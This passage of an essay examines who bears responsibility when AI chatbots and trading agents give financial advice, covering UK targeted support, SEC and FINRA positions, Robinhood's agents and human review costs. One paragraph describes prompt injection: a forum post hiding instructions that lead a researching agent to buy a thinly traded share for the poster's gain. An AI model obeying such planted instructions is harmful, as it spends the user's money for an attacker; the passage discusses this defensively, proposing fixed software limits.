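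The regime covers only investment products and pensions, and firms need a new permission to use it, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes. CMS's *Targeted support* describes two limits that matter for language models. A firm may not define its groups in so much detail that the result resembles individual advice. It must also stop if it knows, or ought to know, that the suggestion may be unsuitable for the person, for example because of something they volunteered.

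A chatbot makes the second limit hard to manage because it encourages people to volunteer information. If a British version of our client fits the group for the diversified fund but mentions the card debt in passing, the firm should withhold the suggestion, so its software has to recognise that the remark matters. Linked accounts and stored memories could make this harder, because a firm that already holds the card balance may struggle to argue that it could not have known about the debt. A short form with fixed questions would be easier to control but would miss a debt that none of its questions covered.

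*FCA's targeted support rules set to take effect from April 2026* (Baxter, 2025) reports an estimate that at least 18 million people will use targeted support within a decade. The forecast predates the launch, but it shows the scale of the need in a country where only 9% of consumers use traditional advice. Customers can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order firms to pay compensation. The FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review (Targeted Support) Instrument 2026* changes the complaints rules as well, jointly with the ombudsman.

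### Who pays when a general chatbot is wrong

Users of general chatbots have much less protection. The FCA states that people who use general-purpose language models are not receiving regulated advice, and warns that the answers may be misleading, inaccurate or outdated. *AI Chatbots Giving Millions of Brits Financial Advice Nobody Approved* dates the FCA's latest report on the matter to March 2026. Bagattini and colleagues report that ESMA gave a similar warning in 2025, and note that many AI investing tools have developed outside regulated firms.

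Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. There is a good case for that, because our client could receive the same recommendation from a chatbot as from an adviser and lose the same amount by following it. In the FCA's favour, a rule that treated every chatbot as an adviser would cover a lot of ordinary conversation about money, but that defence is weaker when a company builds a personal finance feature, connects it to bank accounts and charges a subscription.

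The US position is also unsettled for companies that make chatbots. Brian Daly, head of investment management at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has asked whether a model might itself have to register as an investment adviser, according to Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*. The SEC was still gathering views in November 2026. Alois (2026), in *SEC And AI*, describes a roundtable scheduled for November 9 on how market participants use AI and its risks.

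The position is much clearer for registered advisers. Using AI does not reduce an adviser's fiduciary duty, according to the law firm Charltons Quantum's summary of a speech from Daly's division. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins makes a similar point about wrongdoing in general, saying that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium" (quoted in Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI*). In October, The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reported that Daly had told advisers not to wait for special rules. An adviser who sends our client a model's unsuitable recommendation is therefore as responsible for it as one who wrote it personally.

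Brokers that let customers connect outside agents fall between these cases. When Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own AI agents in May, it disclosed that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit these agents, and that customers "assume all risk" for the orders. In the same announcement, Robinhood said its support staff can help with disputes by reviewing what the customer asked for and what the agent did.

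A disclaimer like this cannot remove a duty that the law imposes, because US securities law voids any agreement in which a customer waives compliance with that law. If an agent's suggestion counted as Robinhood's own recommendation, Regulation Best Interest would apply even if the customer had accepted the disclaimer. Otherwise, the disclaimer would mostly restate the customer's existing legal position.

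In June, two Democratic members of Congress and five colleagues wrote to the SEC (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes a broker's obligations, when an agent or its developer must register, and what liability developers bear. They also urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in software that guides investors, which it had withdrawn in June 2025. For example, a broker has a conflict if it earns more from customers who trade more. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) points out that the letter requests information and does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

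Past cases suggest that companies are held responsible for their automated systems. In 2022 Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled clients about how much cash its automated portfolios held and what that would cost them. In 2024 two advisory firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. That year a Canadian tribunal also ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. None of these cases decides who pays when a general chatbot recommends an unsuitable share, so our client should assume for now that it would bear the loss.

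### Agents that can spend and trade

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on December 2 OpenAI extended them from its $100 monthly plan to its $20 plan, and to Britain and the European Economic Area. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that detects a price cut on a television the user has just bought and starts a refund request once the user approves.

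In November, OpenAI launched a digital wallet for some purchases, available to US subscribers on the $100 plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never sees the card details, and every purchase needs a security check. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time.

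These checks protect well against a purchase the user never wanted, and card companies can reverse some disputed payments. They are less useful against a bad decision. If our client approves an order for $20,000 of shares because the agent's explanation sounded convincing, the scan confirms only that the client approved it. The client also can't return the shares for a refund if their price falls, though a shop may take back a television.

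In September Robinhood began offering trading agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models to its roughly 29 million customers. A customer can type an instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock" or have the agent watch the market overnight. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting the agents to be financial advice, and likens acting on their suggestions to acting on something from the internet or a friend. That comparison seems weak because Robinhood holds the customer's money, chooses which models are on offer and places the order, which a friend does not usually do.

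Reports differ on whether customers have to approve each order by default. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) describes approval as a setting that customers can switch off, while Roberts describes it as one they can switch on. The difference matters because many people never change a default setting.

Approving each order also becomes impractical as the number of orders grows. More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for their own agents by late September, and Roberts reports that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day per account, so many of these transactions were probably requests for data. Even if only one in ten was an order, the average customer would spend ten minutes a day on approvals at 30 seconds each, and few people would keep that up.

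FINRA's latest advice to brokerages is much more cautious. Almazora reports that FINRA suggests giving agents narrow access, keeping them out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, logging their activity in detail, and making clear who can shut them down. These suggestions are for a firm's own controls and do not stop customers from trading through agents. It is still odd that a brokerage might keep its own agents away from the trading system while inviting customers, who usually know less, to connect theirs.

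Foster and Sherman also raise prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or message. An agent researching our client's company could open a forum post that tells it to buy a different, thinly traded share, so that the post's author can sell at a higher price. No instruction from the client reliably prevents this, so the limits should sit in software that the agent cannot change. For our client, they could be:

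- a separate account holding $2,000, not the full $51,000 left after repaying the card
- no borrowing, short selling or options, some of which can lose more than the deposit
- a monthly total as well as a limit on each order
- a short list of diversified funds that the agent may buy without asking
- the client's approval for everything else

Without the monthly limit, an agent with enough money in the account could spend $20,000 in 40 orders of $500 each. Robinhood's separate accounts and order limits cover part of this list. Customers can also disconnect an agent at any time, which stops new orders but does not undo earlier ones.

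### What a human reviewer adds

Regulators often ask for a human to oversee the model. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that Daly said systems that can carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's description of oversight includes logs of prompts and outputs, a record of which model version was in use, and regular checks for errors and bias. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that few firms have clear policies on human oversight.

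Review is worth paying for only if the reviewer finds enough expensive errors:

net benefit of a review = p × c × L − r

Here p is the probability that an answer contains a serious error, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, L is the average loss from such an error, and r is the cost of the review. In the first Finance Agent test, an expert's time cost $25.66 per question. If checking an answer takes a third as long as writing one, r is about $8.55. The other figures in the table are invented.

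| Case | p | c | L | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 5% | 60% | $1,000 | $21.45 |
| Reviewer who approves almost everything | 5% | 10% | $1,000 | −$3.55 |
| Careful reviewer, minor question | 5% | 60% | $100 | −$5.55 |

The middle row shows the harm that automation bias can do. A reviewer who has approved 200 consecutive sound drafts has little reason to expect a fault in the next. DLA Piper (2025) reads FINRA's report as a warning against setting up a system and then forgetting about it. A careless review can be worse than none if the client takes more risk because they believe a professional has checked the advice.

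A firm can measure c by planting known errors in a sample of drafts. If reviewers catch 6 of 50, c is about 12%, and the firm needs a different process before it relies on their review. For large decisions, reviewers could write down their own recommendation before opening the model's. This takes longer, but it forces them to think about the client before they see a fluent answer. Reviewers also need the authority and time to reject drafts, since someone with a target of 100 approvals a day will probably approve flawed drafts to meet it.

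People cannot feasibly review every answer a model gives to consumers. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about their finances. Checking one answer for each of them, at $8.55 and five and a half minutes per answer, would cost about $1.7 billion a month and require more than 100,000 full-time reviewers. A company could instead have reviewers check the cases that matter most, such as a large withdrawal from a pension, and a random sample of the rest.

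### Strict rules and the loss of cheap advice

Requiring a professional to approve every personal recommendation would prevent some harm, but it would also make advice too expensive for many people. Suppose 1,000 people with credit card debt ask a free chatbot what to do. Of these, 800 save $1,000 each by following the answer, 50 lose $3,000 each, and the rest are unaffected. Together they gain a net $650,000.

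Now suppose a rule requires a $300 review that catches every harmful answer, and 40% of each group pay for it while the others get no advice. The 320 people who still benefit save $320,000 and the reviews cost $120,000, so the total gain falls to $200,000. The strict rule therefore leaves people worse off overall than the free chatbot does. But if each harmful answer cost $20,000, the free chatbot would produce a combined loss of $200,000, and people would be much better off with the rule.

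Rules that bind only some companies can also push people towards the others. PaymentsJournal's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Buy Stocks for Users* quotes Robinhood's chief legal counsel, Daniel Gallagher, who thinks it is "not good policy" to send investors to third parties for advice. AI companies face lighter rules than brokers and advisers when they give such advice. Robinhood would profit from looser rules for brokers, but the complaint is fair, because a bank that refuses to answer a client's question does not protect them if they then ask a general chatbot.

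Loosening the rules for brokers is one response, and applying some of them to AI companies is another. Targeted support is a reasonable compromise for common situations, but it covers only investments and pensions, which leaves out the card debt, where cheap help would do the most good. The two halves of our client's question also carry very different risks if the answer is wrong. A chatbot needs no professional's approval to recommend repaying the card, because the client would still have $51,000 and the worst likely outcome is a smaller cash reserve. A recommendation to put $20,000 into one company, whether a person or a model writes it, should come only from a business that must check that the investment suits the client and must compensate the client if it fails to check.
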